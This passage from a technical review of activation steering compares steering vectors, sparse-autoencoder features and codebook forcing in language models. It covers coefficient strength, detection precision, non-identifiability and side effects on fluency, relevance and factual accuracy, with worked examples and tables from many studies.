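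Their work may also explain why Subramani and colleagues saw no change in "the taste is excellent!" at coefficients of 0.5 and 1.0. The probabilities can shift well before any new word becomes likely enough to appear in the text.

### How far researchers can turn it up

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, measured how strongly a model can be steered before its text gets worse. Morise asked Llama 3.1 8B to write a question about a debate topic and used only steering to control which of seven kinds of question it wrote, such as one about causes or about alternatives. A judge model identified the kind of each question and rated its fluency and form from 0 to 5. Each result is an average over 200 test items.

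Raising α made the target kind of question more common and eventually lowered the ratings, but the trade-off varied widely between kinds. When the average rating had to be at least 4.5, steering produced the target kind 97% of the time for questions about consequences, 85% for evidence and only 44% for causes. Without that requirement, the figure for causes reached about 70%. Ratings for causes and evidence began to fall at lower strengths than ratings for the other kinds. Morise suggests that the unsteered model rarely asks such questions, so steering has to push it further from its normal output.

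On Gemma-2-9B, Morise tried coefficients from −180 to 300 in steps of 30. The best values at layer 31 produced the target kind 80% to 100% of the time, with an average rating of at least 4.9. The judge and task were the same, but the SAE was different. A second setting, used when building the vector, limits how far any one SAE feature can push the output away from ordinary text. Morise found that loosening this limit did not always make steering stronger, so the user has to tune the two settings together.

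Coefficients from different models are hard to compare because activations differ greatly in size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length of the residual stream at the layers they steered. It was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. Multiplying a vector of length 1 by a coefficient of 10 would therefore make it more than a quarter as long as the average activation in the Llama model, but less than 1% as long in the Qwen model. They adjusted for this by trying coefficients up to 1,000 in Qwen, 400 in Gemma and 10 in Llama.

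### Shifting only the tokens that need it

Adding a constant steering vector applies the same push to every token, including tokens that already express the attribute. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that avoid this in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave models a system prompt (standing instructions) that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then used steering to make them honest or compassionate again.

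For each attribute, they fitted a classifier to activations from good and bad responses. It provides a direction $\hat v$ of length 1 and a boundary $m$ between the two groups. A token's projection $\rho$ is its position along that direction. Good responses have an average projection of $\mu^+$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma^+$, and bad ones an average of $\mu^-$. Herbster and colleagues then compared three ways of changing an activation $h$:

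- Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient (SwFC) changes every token to $h + \alpha(\mu^+ - \mu^-)\hat v$. An α of 1 moves each token by the distance between the average bad response and the average good one.
- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) changes only tokens with $\rho < m$, and moves all of them to the same position, $\mu^+ + \alpha\sigma^+$.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) also changes only tokens with $\rho < m$, but adds $2\alpha(m - \rho)\hat v$. An α of 1 reflects each of these tokens to the other side of the boundary.

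Suppose the average bad response is at 0, the average good one is at 4, the standard deviation is 1 and the boundary is at 2. With an α of 1, the three methods move tokens as follows.

| Starting position | SwFC | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The token at 3 needs no correction, but SwFC pushes it far beyond the average good response. The other two methods leave it unchanged. The token at 1.5 is close to the boundary. StMP moves it only slightly, whereas StTP moves it to 5.

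The coefficient α also has a different meaning in each method. An α of 0 turns off SwFC and StMP, but StTP would still move tokens to the average good response. With StMP, an α of 0.5 moves tokens exactly to the boundary.

Herbster and colleagues tried many layers and coefficients on Llama-3.3-70B. At their best settings, the three methods worked about equally well. A judge model rated honesty at roughly 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion at 71 to 78, with coherence between about 87 and 95. But SwFC performed much worse after small changes to the layer or coefficient, whereas StTP and StMP worked well over a wider range and did less damage to the model's general abilities.

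These methods make the search easier, but the researchers still had to choose a layer, a coefficient and whether to steer the prompt. They looked for the strongest effect that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. The boundary can also be wrong for other kinds of text. On Llama, ordinary prompts unrelated to honesty often fell near or below the honesty boundary, so StTP shifted tokens that needed no correction.

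StTP and forcing a code both replace a value instead of adding to it. But StTP changes an activation along only one direction, while all-codes forcing replaces a head's entire output.

### Is a feature a point or a direction?

How models represent features partly determines whether users need a continuous coefficient. Researchers who work with steering vectors usually assume that a feature is a direction, and that the distance along it shows how strong the feature is or how likely it is to be present. Tamkin and colleagues call this view features-as-directions. A code fits a different view, features-as-points, in which a feature is either present or absent.

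The first of three arguments against directions is that one direction can hold several features. Suppose a network takes the distance $x$ along a direction and computes three scores, $x$, $2x - 1$ and $5x - 7$. The first score is the highest at $x = 0.5$, the second at $x = 1.5$ and the third at $x = 3$. The network can therefore treat low, medium and high values as three different features, and a user who turned up the steering coefficient would move from one to the next.

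The second argument is that a continuous value is hard to interpret. If a feature has a value of 0.52, it may be unclear whether the property is weakly present or the model is only moderately confident that it is present. The third argument is that small values can carry hidden information, as they can in neurons, whereas a code that is off contributes nothing.

The main objection to discrete codes is that they are either on or off, while attributes such as sentiment come in degrees. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that several codes together, or separate codes for different degrees, could express this variation. They also reply that codebook models predict text well even with only on-or-off codes.

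Their suggestion is about what a model can represent. To control the degree of an attribute, a user would also have to find out which codes or combinations of codes stand for its mild and strong versions. In the stories model, one code for negative emotions is active on "nervous", "scared" and "fearful", so forcing it on would not let a user choose between nervousness and terror. Other codes might make that distinction, but nobody has tested this.

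The argument from performance is also weaker than it seems. The Wikipedia model with k = 8 predicted 46.7% of tokens correctly, compared with 50.5% for the same model finetuned without codebooks. The codebook model therefore lost some information, although these figures don't show whether that information concerned degrees.

### What happens when features can only be on or off

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tested the point view more directly. They trained pairs of networks on the activations of two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B. The networks in each pair differed only in the weights allowed for active features, which could be any positive number in one network but had to be 1 in the other. Most of the networks were transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input.

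The problem that motivated the research appears in one of the continuous features, which was active inside Python code documentation in the top 70% of its range but in many kinds of unrelated text at lower values. Someone who read only the strongest examples would have missed this.

To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model write an explanation of each feature and then use it to judge whether the feature was on in new examples. In the smaller model, on-or-off features scored at least as well as continuous ones at every layer and every value of k they tried. But when they gave more weight to features that were on more often, the continuous features scored slightly higher.

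The difference came from a few on-or-off features that were on very often and had no clear meaning. In one layer, the most frequent one was on for more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature was on for more than a tenth. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information normally stored in small weights had moved into these features. The on-or-off networks also reconstructed activations less accurately than the continuous ones, and inserting them into the language model raised its loss more.

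The larger model was an exception. Its on-or-off features scored 0.880 on one of the tests, compared with 0.779 for continuous features, and they still scored higher after weighting by frequency (0.801 compared with 0.658). But these results come from a single training run, while the researchers repeated the experiments on the smaller model three times.

For steering, the unweighted scores may matter more, because a user picks which features to force and can ignore the frequent, meaningless ones. But a feature with a clear meaning doesn't necessarily have much influence on the output. When Quirke and colleagues removed groups of on-or-off features from one layer, all but the two most interpretable groups had about the same effect on the loss. Those two had a larger effect.

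These results may not fully apply to codebook models, because Quirke and colleagues left the language model unchanged, whereas a codebook model adapts to its codes during finetuning. But codebooks may have the same problem with frequent features, since a few codes in the stories model were also active extremely often.

Quirke and colleagues suggest mixing on-or-off and continuous features in one network, because some concepts are naturally discrete and others continuous. They do not recommend on-or-off features for most purposes. A mix would also suit steering, since a user could switch a topic on and still adjust the sentiment by degrees.

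### Does a label hold at every strength?

Researchers usually label an SAE feature by reading the text where it is most active, then check the label by steering with the feature at one typical coefficient. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried a range of coefficients and found evidence that one direction can have different effects at different strengths.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model included such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding the feature's direction at a coefficient of 1,000 eliminated the disclaimers, though it should have made them more common. At 500, the model instead spoke like a contemplative philosopher, but only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. With a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B, a coefficient of −200 replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we", and the text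 stayed coherent by every measure used.

Not all features behaved this way. In the Qwen model, the effect of a feature for humans creating art changed steadily with strength. A feature for metaphysical questions seemed to reverse, but only because the text was breaking down. There was no other coherent switch among the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features, because strengths high enough to change the style had already damaged the text. The Gemma feature is therefore the only clear example, so it is hard to say how common such switches are.

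They also found that interventions of the same size can have very different effects. They subtracted three related Qwen features at once, each with a coefficient of 500. The three directions overlap slightly, so their sum has a length of 1.91 and the total shift was about 955, close to subtracting one feature with a coefficient of 1,000. After this subtraction, 7 of 72 texts contained placeholders where recipes and instructions should have had content. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount caused this in only 6 of 2,400 texts. A user therefore cannot predict the strength of the effect from the coefficient alone, even when it is scaled to the size of the activations.

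Codes avoid part of this problem because researchers label a code by reading text in which the model selected it once, and one-code forcing usually adds it at that same strength. All-codes forcing uses several copies of a code, though the model never selects the same code twice by itself. It still had the stronger effect on all four Wikipedia topics, but Tamkin and colleagues didn't test any number of copies between one and all, so they could have missed a peak at, say, four.

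## How precise is each method?

Codes detect features of the input much more reliably than single neurons do, but Tamkin and colleagues did not compare codes with steering vectors or trained classifiers. A direction that detects a concept very well can still fail to produce it when used for steering. Steering vectors usually change a single layer, while forcing a topic with codes means editing several attention heads.

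Precision can mean three things here. A code or direction is precise in detection if it is on only when the intended concept is present. An edit is precise in location if it changes few parts of the model. Its result is precise if only the intended attribute of the output changes.

### Codes against neurons

A detector's precision is the share of tokens it turns on for that have the feature. Its recall is the share of tokens with the feature that it turns on for. A code is either on or off, so it has a single precision and a single recall, while a neuron's precision and recall depend on the activation threshold for counting it as on.

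Suppose the finite-state machine is in state 40 at 100 tokens of a long text.

| Detector | Tokens where it is on | Of these, in state 40 | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 93 | 90 | 97 | 90 |
| Neuron, high threshold | 20 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Same neuron, lower threshold | 128 | 90 | 70 | 90 |

With a high threshold, the neuron has perfect precision but misses 80 of the 100 tokens. Tamkin and colleagues therefore set each neuron's threshold so that its recall matched the code's, then picked the neuron with the highest precision. State codes averaged 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. On average, about 3% of a code's activations were in the wrong state, compared with about 30% of a neuron's.

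This doesn't show that codes detect states better than directions do. In the k = 1 model, an MLP block always outputs exactly one code. If the codes have about the same length, the dot product of that output with the code for state 40 is highest when the model has selected that code. So a classifier that used the code as a direction, with a suitable threshold, would detect state 40 exactly as well as the code does. Single neurons are a weak baseline in a model that has to represent far more features than it has neurons. On ordinary models, the difference of means was among the best detectors in *AxBench*, but its score there uses a different measure and can't be compared with the 97.1%.

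Tamkin and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary text. They collected codes that seemed to have a simple meaning, such as "years beginning with 2", and wrote a text-matching pattern for each one. On average, the codes matched these patterns with over 30% higher precision than the best neurons at the same recall.

They call this experiment preliminary and give two caveats. First, the patterns are imperfect. The one for countries, for example, lists only some countries and spellings, so the true precision of both codes and neurons is probably higher. Second, and more seriously, they wrote the patterns for codes they had already judged interpretable, which favours the codes. They reply that they searched every neuron in the network for the one that best matched each pattern. (They put the number of neurons at 410 million, but that is the number of parameters. A model of this shape has about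 98,000 MLP neurons.) This only partly answers the objection, because the patterns were still written for codes. A fairer test would also start from the most interpretable neurons, write patterns for them and look for the codes that match best.

### When a code stands for more than its label

Some codes in the finite-state-machine model turn on for several states. Tamkin and colleagues call a code pure if it turns on for only one state or one combination of a state and the next digit. Nearly all codes were pure in the first layer where they appeared, but a smaller share were pure in later layers.

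The model used only 247 codes in the last MLP layer, too few to give each of the 100 states and 686 combinations its own, so some had to share. States or combinations that shared a code had much more similar next-digit predictions than random pairs did. The researchers suggest that the early layers work out which state the machine is in, and the later ones turn this into a prediction, for which some distinctions no longer matter.

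Sharing a code between two states is fairly harmless for steering if the states lead to nearly the same digits, because forcing the code then gives nearly the right prediction for either. It matters more for interpreting the code, since a code shared by two equally common states has a precision of only 50% for each. At most about 6% of the codes included in the 97.1% average can be shared this way, even if all the others are perfect.

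Codes that turn on beside the relevant word, like the one for fighting, are harder to score. Another code in the stories model relates to finding things, but in a sentence where two children found a ball in a hut, it turns on at "the". A pattern that looked for the word "found" would give this code a precision of zero, although the code clearly follows the idea. Codes like this are very unlikely to have been included in the test with text patterns, which required a simple match between code and word.

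The tested codes are therefore a favourable sample. Even in the finite-state-machine model, some codes followed no pattern the researchers could recognise, and they don't report how many. A user can use the precision of the best codes to estimate how well a clear code for a topic will work, but not how likely they are to find one.

### Why detecting a concept is not the same as producing it

Suppose an activation has two numbers. Both are 2 in texts about weddings and 0 in all other texts, and the later layers use only the first. A detector that reads only the second number finds every wedding text, but raising that number doesn't steer the model, because no later layer uses it.

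A feature's effect on the output can also differ from what its label suggests. For example, a feature that activates on the word "San" may help the model predict "Francisco". Adding its direction would then make the model write "Francisco", even though everyone who read the feature's examples would have labelled it "San".

SAE features can have both problems because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, whether or not later layers use the result. Codes are partly protected because the whole model is trained to predict text while it can pass on only codes, though this doesn't guarantee that each code matters.

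*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* measured the gap between interpretability and steering performance in 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. For the interpretability score, a language model described each feature and then predicted which new texts would activate it. The steering score came from applying the *AxBench* method to 100 features from each SAE.

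The two scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If you pick two SAEs at random, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest (tau = 0.54) for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 features active per token. For SAEs with 520 or more active features per token, it was slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero. These figures compare averages for whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the clearest features within an SAE are also the best ones for steering.

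To find features that do steer, the researchers amplified one feature at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Many features barely changed it at all. Keeping those with large changes roughly doubled the steering scores, which can range from 0 to 2:

| Model | No selection | Selected by an earlier output-based method | Selected by change in confidence |
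|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52% over the earlier method, but the gains calculated from these scores are 41%, 37% and 13%. The new scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. Still, both selection methods beat no selection by a wide margin, so it is worth checking a feature's effect on the output before steering with it.

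The paper also claims that interpretability no longer matters once the best features have been chosen. Its evidence is a tau of −0.069 between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection. But the percentage gain doesn't measure how well the selected features steer. An SAE that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain, so interpretable SAEs could show small gains and still steer better after selection.

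### Choosing a hundred features at once

Many methods combine a large number of SAE features into one steering vector. They compare the features' activity on texts with and without the desired attribute, rank the features by the difference and keep the top ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested whether the highest-ranked features are the best ones to steer with.

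They kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked between 50th and 150th. In 32 such draws, some mixed sets steered better than the top 100. If all these features were about equally useful, a few sets would have done so by luck, but then the ranking would be of little use within this range. Adding more features didn't reliably help either. As the number grew from 100 to 1,500, success rates rose at first and then levelled off or fell.

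Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. Some of these rank high and others low, though they may all steer similarly. They propose keeping a core of high-ranked features and adding, at reduced weight, the features with the most similar directions.

This raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, which covered two models (Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B), four ranking methods and three tasks. The average gain was only about 1.4 percentage points. The largest gain was in making Llama's text less toxic, where the rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. The smallest was 0.02 points.

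Such a vector can include features that seem unrelated to its purpose. The top five features for reducing toxicity in Gemma included one for anger and one for vulgar sexual language, but the first was labelled as creativity in art and design, and the third as medical test results. The labels may be wrong, or the two sets of texts may have differed in more than toxicity. Either way, a user can't tell from the labels what the vector will change.

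### Can different vectors have the same effect?

In the wedding example, the difference of means is (2, 2), and steering with it works because of the first number. The vectors (2, 0) and (2, −5) would work just as well, even though (2, 2) and (2, −5) point in quite different directions (their cosine similarity is −0.39). Nobody could tell from the output alone which of these vectors the model uses for weddings.

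Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state this problem in general terms. A quantity is identifiable if the available observations are enough to single out its value. For a small change to an activation $h$, the model's scores for the next token change approximately in proportion:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

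Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of each number in the activation on each score. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

and $v + v_0$ steers exactly like $v$. Any multiple of $v_0$ would do, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. More prompts don't help if later layers ignore $v_0$ on all of them.

The algebra is sound, but how far it applies to real models depends on how many such ignored directions they have, if any. The researchers estimated this for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B by recording activations on 200 prompts and counting the dimensions in which they varied. They found about 60 out of 4,096 in Llama and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen. But with one activation per prompt, the count couldn't have exceeded 200. The researchers also acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions in which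 activations vary are the same as those later layers respond to.

The researchers also tested the idea by steering. For each of five traits, such as formality and politeness, they built a vector from 50 pairs of prompts, then made a second version by adding a random direction at right angles to it. Classifiers rated the trait in texts generated with each version. The ratings differed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 commonly treated as negligible. However, the added direction may have been relatively small, because it had a length of 1 and nothing in the method scales the steering vector to the same length. In a later test that included other kinds of prompts, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 on the familiar prompts, which the researchers attributed to noisy classifiers.

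A separate measurement, this time using a random direction as long as the steering vector, gave a different result. Adding the random direction changed the model's raw scores for the next token by 54% to 105% as much as adding the steering vector did, so it clearly affected the later layers.

Venkatesh and Kurapath nevertheless count this as support, because replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores even more. The ratio of the smaller change to the larger ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing a vector means removing one and adding another. If the two are at right angles and equally long, the total change is √2 times as long as either one, by Pythagoras. Adding any direction with an ordinary effect should therefore give a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71, and the five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

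They also compared the difference-of-means vector with one from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most. The two vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait ratings under the two vectors differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. The comparison doesn't include ratings without steering, so the ratings may have been similar because neither vector had much effect.

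The experiments show that a steering vector can contain a large extra component that shifts the model's predictions about as much as the useful part does, and that a test rating only the intended trait may not detect it. This may matter more to a user than whether very different vectors are interchangeable, which the experiments don't show.

The mathematical argument also applies to codes. If forcing a code works, adding a direction that has no effect would work equally well, so success doesn't prove that the code is the only correct representation of the topic. But a codebook model can output only sums of codes from its list, and researchers can check separately when each code turns on. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that constraints such as sparsity might make steering directions identifiable, though they didn't test any. Codebooks impose a constraint of this kind, but nobody seems to have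 checked whether two training runs would produce the same codes.

### How much of the model each edit changes

All-codes forcing changed only about 1% to 3% of the Wikipedia model's heads (4 heads for video games and 11 for songs), while the state swap had to cover several MLP layers. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that a model can represent the same information in several places. They also found that one layer can hold different information at different positions, so they warn against claiming that a layer or head "stores" a concept.

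Researchers usually add a steering vector at just one layer. This changes the residual stream, which every later layer depends on, but only along one direction. Forcing codes changes few components but can replace much more information. In the Wikipedia model, all-codes forcing fixes all 64 numbers that a head outputs, so forcing the video-game codes can alter the residual stream along up to 256 of its 1,024 dimensions, and forcing the song codes can alter it along up to 704.

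An edit can also be limited to certain tokens. Forced topic codes and most steering vectors act on the whole text, but *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* introduces a trained vector that acts only on a few tokens of the prompt. On *AxBench*, it outperformed vectors that act on the whole text, so editing more tokens doesn't necessarily make steering more effective.

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, varied the steering from token to token. To make two small models less toxic, Makarov sorted activations from toxic comments into 32 clusters, gave each cluster its own shift towards non-toxic text, and moved each token's activation mainly by the shifts of its nearest clusters. This shifted function words and punctuation less than a single difference-of-means vector did, and words typical of toxic comments at least as much. At high strength, it left 37% to 39% less toxicity than the single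 vector on Gemma-2-2B and 51% to 61% less on Granite-3.1-2B, although one of two other toxicity classifiers didn't confirm the result for Gemma. A version that was built from the same clusters but shifted all tokens almost alike also left 14% to 30% less toxicity than the single vector, so part of the improvement may come from a better overall direction rather than from treating tokens differently.

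## What else changes when the model is steered?

A codebook model predicts text less accurately and runs more slowly than an ordinary version of the same model, even when nobody forces a code. A steering vector doesn't affect an ordinary model's accuracy or speed while it is switched off. Switching it on can make the text less relevant and less fluent, introduce false claims, and change attributes that the user wanted to leave alone. Several groups have measured these side effects. Tamkin and colleagues measured how much codebooks reduce accuracy and speed when no code is forced, but collected very little evidence about the side effects of forcing one.

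### What a codebook costs before anyone forces a code

When Tamkin and colleagues finetuned the 410-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles without codebooks, its loss was 2.41. The version they steered, with codebooks on the attention heads and k = 8, had a loss of 2.74. The gap is easier to judge as a difference in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. The ratio of the two perplexities is

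$$\frac{e^{2.74}}{e^{2.41}} = e^{0.33} \approx 1.39$$

so the codebooks raise perplexity by about 39%. The next table includes the other versions that the researchers trained, with perplexities calculated from their losses.

| Model finetuned on Wikipedia | Loss | Perplexity | Next-token accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.41 | 11.1 | 50.5 |
| Same, attention codebooks, k = 8 (the steered model) | 2.74 | 15.5 | 46.7 |
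| Same, attention codebooks, k = 64 | 2.55 | 12.8 | 48.4 |
| Same, MLP codebooks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 20.7 | 42.5 |
| Same, MLP codebooks in 16 pieces, k = 64 each | 2.57 | 13.1 | 48.5 |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.72 | 15.2 | 46.8 |

The steered model predicts Wikipedia text about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters, less than half as many as the original model has. Yet it stores 60% more parameters than the original, because its 384 codebooks each hold 10,000 codes of 64 numbers, or about 246 million numbers in total.

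Raising k to 64 cuts the increase in perplexity to 15%. It would probably also weaken the effect of forcing one code, because the forced code would replace one of 64 codes in a head instead of one of eight. Tamkin and colleagues report no steering results at k = 64, so it is unclear how much control a user would lose in exchange for the extra accuracy.

Adding codebooks hurt the one-layer stories model less than the Wikipedia model. Its loss was 1.66, compared with 1.57 for a model finetuned without codebooks, so its perplexity was about 9% higher. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that the stories model has only one layer of codebooks, while errors in the Wikipedia model can build up over 24 layers. The stories model had a loss of 1.82 before any finetuning, so the codebook version does better than the model it started from, but only because it had more training on the stories.

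The researchers measured all these losses on the same kind of text they used for finetuning. Finetuning may have made the Wikipedia model worse at dialogue or computer code, with or without codebooks, but they don't report testing this.

Codebooks also slow down text generation. On an A100 graphics processor, the ordinary 410-million-parameter model generated 14.8 tokens per second and the codebook model only 4.6, a drop of 68.9%. With FAISS, a library that speeds up the search for the most similar codes, the codebook model reached 7.2 tokens per second, still 51.5% slower than the ordinary model. In a 70-million-parameter model, codebooks reduced speed by 51.5% without FAISS and 34.9% with it. The researchers consider these speeds usable and expect better search software to narrow the gap.

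A steering vector has no permanent drawback of this kind, because a user can switch it off. Switching it on adds one vector to the residual stream at each token, which takes almost no time. A user of codes could get some of this flexibility by running the codebook model only for steered texts and the ordinary model for the rest, but would then have to store both models.

### What forcing did to the rest of the text

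Tamkin and colleagues note in a caption that the steered stories are "often incoherent", although the topics mostly enter them grammatically. In the story steered toward fire, a boy's mother makes him soup and gives him medicine "to help his mommy feel better". The princess story introduces a bird named Tweety, then switches to a princess who wants to "ride the big, pretty castle". The unsteered story printed with them, about a girl who buys apples with her mother, makes sense throughout.

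These examples don't show that forcing caused the incoherence. The comparison includes only one unsteered story, and such a small model often loses track of a plot even when it isn't steered. The researchers didn't rate the coherence of steered or unsteered stories, so we don't know whether the two differ or by how much.

The steered Wikipedia texts have similar problems. The football example opens with "The war was fought in its first forty years", which is hard to make sense of, and then moves on to American football in 1946. The movie example begins with the publication of a novel and names the director of "the film" in the next sentence, without mentioning an adaptation. Both texts count as successes by the keyword measure, although the war and the novel have disappeared from them.

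The finite-state-machine experiment comes closer to a test of side effects. The Jensen–Shannon divergence would have stayed high if swapping the codes had also made digits outside the target state more likely. It was close to zero after the state-plus-digit swap, so that edit had little effect beyond the intended one. But a sequence of random states has no tone, facts or plot, so the experiment can't test whether an edit would damage them.

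### Relevance and fluency under a steering vector

Researchers have tested steering vectors for a much wider range of side effects. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, pirate talk, deception and impersonations of Marie Curie. They built each vector from 200 examples, added it at layer 15, and had GPT-4.1 rate the responses from 0 to 100. For comparison, they prompted the same Llama model and a stronger OpenAI model to produce the same behaviours.

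Steered responses scored 44.0 for relevance to the question, while the two prompted models scored 78.6 and 82.4. For coherence, steered responses scored 49.3 and prompted ones about 88. Steering produced personality traits slightly more strongly than prompting the same Llama model did (90.8 against 87.9), so its main drawback for those traits was lower relevance and coherence. For public figures, steering produced weaker impersonations than prompting did (51.4 against 89.1), and the text became incoherent at lower steering strengths than it did for personality traits.

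The averages for relevance and coherence probably overstate the damage that a careful user would see, because Bas and Novak calculated them across all trials, including those at high coefficients that nobody would choose. They tried coefficients from 1 to 20. Relevance and coherence fell steadily as the coefficient rose and were close to zero at the top of the range, where the behaviours themselves had also weakened.

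A fairer comparison follows each method over its whole range of strengths and asks how much damage comes with a given amount of control. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, did this for 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning, on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They took 500 concepts from the same pool of SAE features as *AxBench* and used eleven measures of side effects:

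- a judge model's ratings of fluency and of relevance to the instruction;
- accuracy on tests of knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and truthfulness;
- obedience to instructions that a program can check;
- social bias in answers to ambiguous questions and to unambiguous ones;
- how often the model complies with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones.

They expressed each change as a share of the measure's range and averaged all eleven. A result of 0.10 means the model got worse by an average of 10% of a measure's range.

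No activation method made the models express the concepts more strongly than a detailed prompt did without also causing more side effects. The most effective activation method was the all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's trained method, which sets the steering strength for each token separately. On a scale from 0 to 2, it raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger. Its combined side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, respectively.

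The result hardly depends on weighting the eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method beat the detailed prompt on both control and side effects. When they drew weights that put nearly all the emphasis on a few measures, this held in 89% of sets for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a steering method that does better than prompting.

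The next table shows part of this trade-off on the larger model, using a separate test on 50 concepts. Each figure is the change from the unsteered model, in points on the judge's 0-to-2 scales. The last column averages over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
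| Detailed prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Blunt prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The difference of means lowered relevance by nearly as much as it strengthened the concept, and the SAE features lowered relevance by more than they strengthened the concept. The blunt prompt, which told the model to bring in the concept even if it had nothing to do with the question, also lowered relevance, by half a point. With Heyman and Vandeputte's method, the model expressed the concept almost as strongly and lost less than half as much relevance, so a user who wants a very strong effect may do better with a trained vector than with a badly worded prompt.

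The vectors came from English examples. In the other four languages, most methods expressed the concept about as strongly as in English but reduced relevance more. A user who checks a vector only in English could therefore underestimate its side effects.

On the smaller model, weak steering with some vectors slightly raised accuracy on the knowledge test. When Yang and colleagues reversed those vectors, the gains disappeared or became losses. This suggests that the gains depended on the particular concept, because a general disturbance of the activations should have had a similar effect in both directions.

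### When steering changes the facts

Fluent, relevant text can still be false. Summaries are useful for testing this because a reader can check every claim against the source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) used difference-of-means vectors to steer summaries of chat conversations, news stories and scientific articles. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and steered for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, usually on 250 source texts per setting.

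Steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for sentiment barely changed the quality of its summaries at coefficients up to about 1.5 in either direction. Above 2, quality dropped in all the models. They first invented facts that suited the attribute, such as good news to make a summary more positive. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the attribute, much as Subramani and colleagues' model did with "bitter". Sentiment vectors led to more invented facts than readability vectors, probably because a model can simplify a sentence without changing what it claims.

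Toxicity was the worst case. The models had been safety-trained, and steering had little effect on toxicity until the coefficient reached about 2. Quality began to suffer at coefficients above 1 and had already fallen sharply by that point. Larger models tolerated strong steering better than smaller ones.

Prompting for the same attributes had almost no effect on quality, but it gave weaker control in the small models. Combining a prompt with a vector let the researchers use a smaller multiple of the vector. To shift the average sentiment of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's summaries by about half a point, on a scale from −1 to 1, they needed a coefficient of roughly 1.5 with the vector alone and 0.5 with a matching prompt. The models began to invent facts only at coefficients well above 0.5.

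### Side effects in text that reads well

Some side effects appear long before the text breaks down. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for them across 67 behaviours, such as taking initiative, explaining in depth and admitting uncertainty. They tested two Gemma 3 models and one Qwen2.5 model, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each behaviour, they found the range of coefficients that left the text intact and steered with five coefficients from that range. A judge model then rated every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. This took about 128,000 responses per model.

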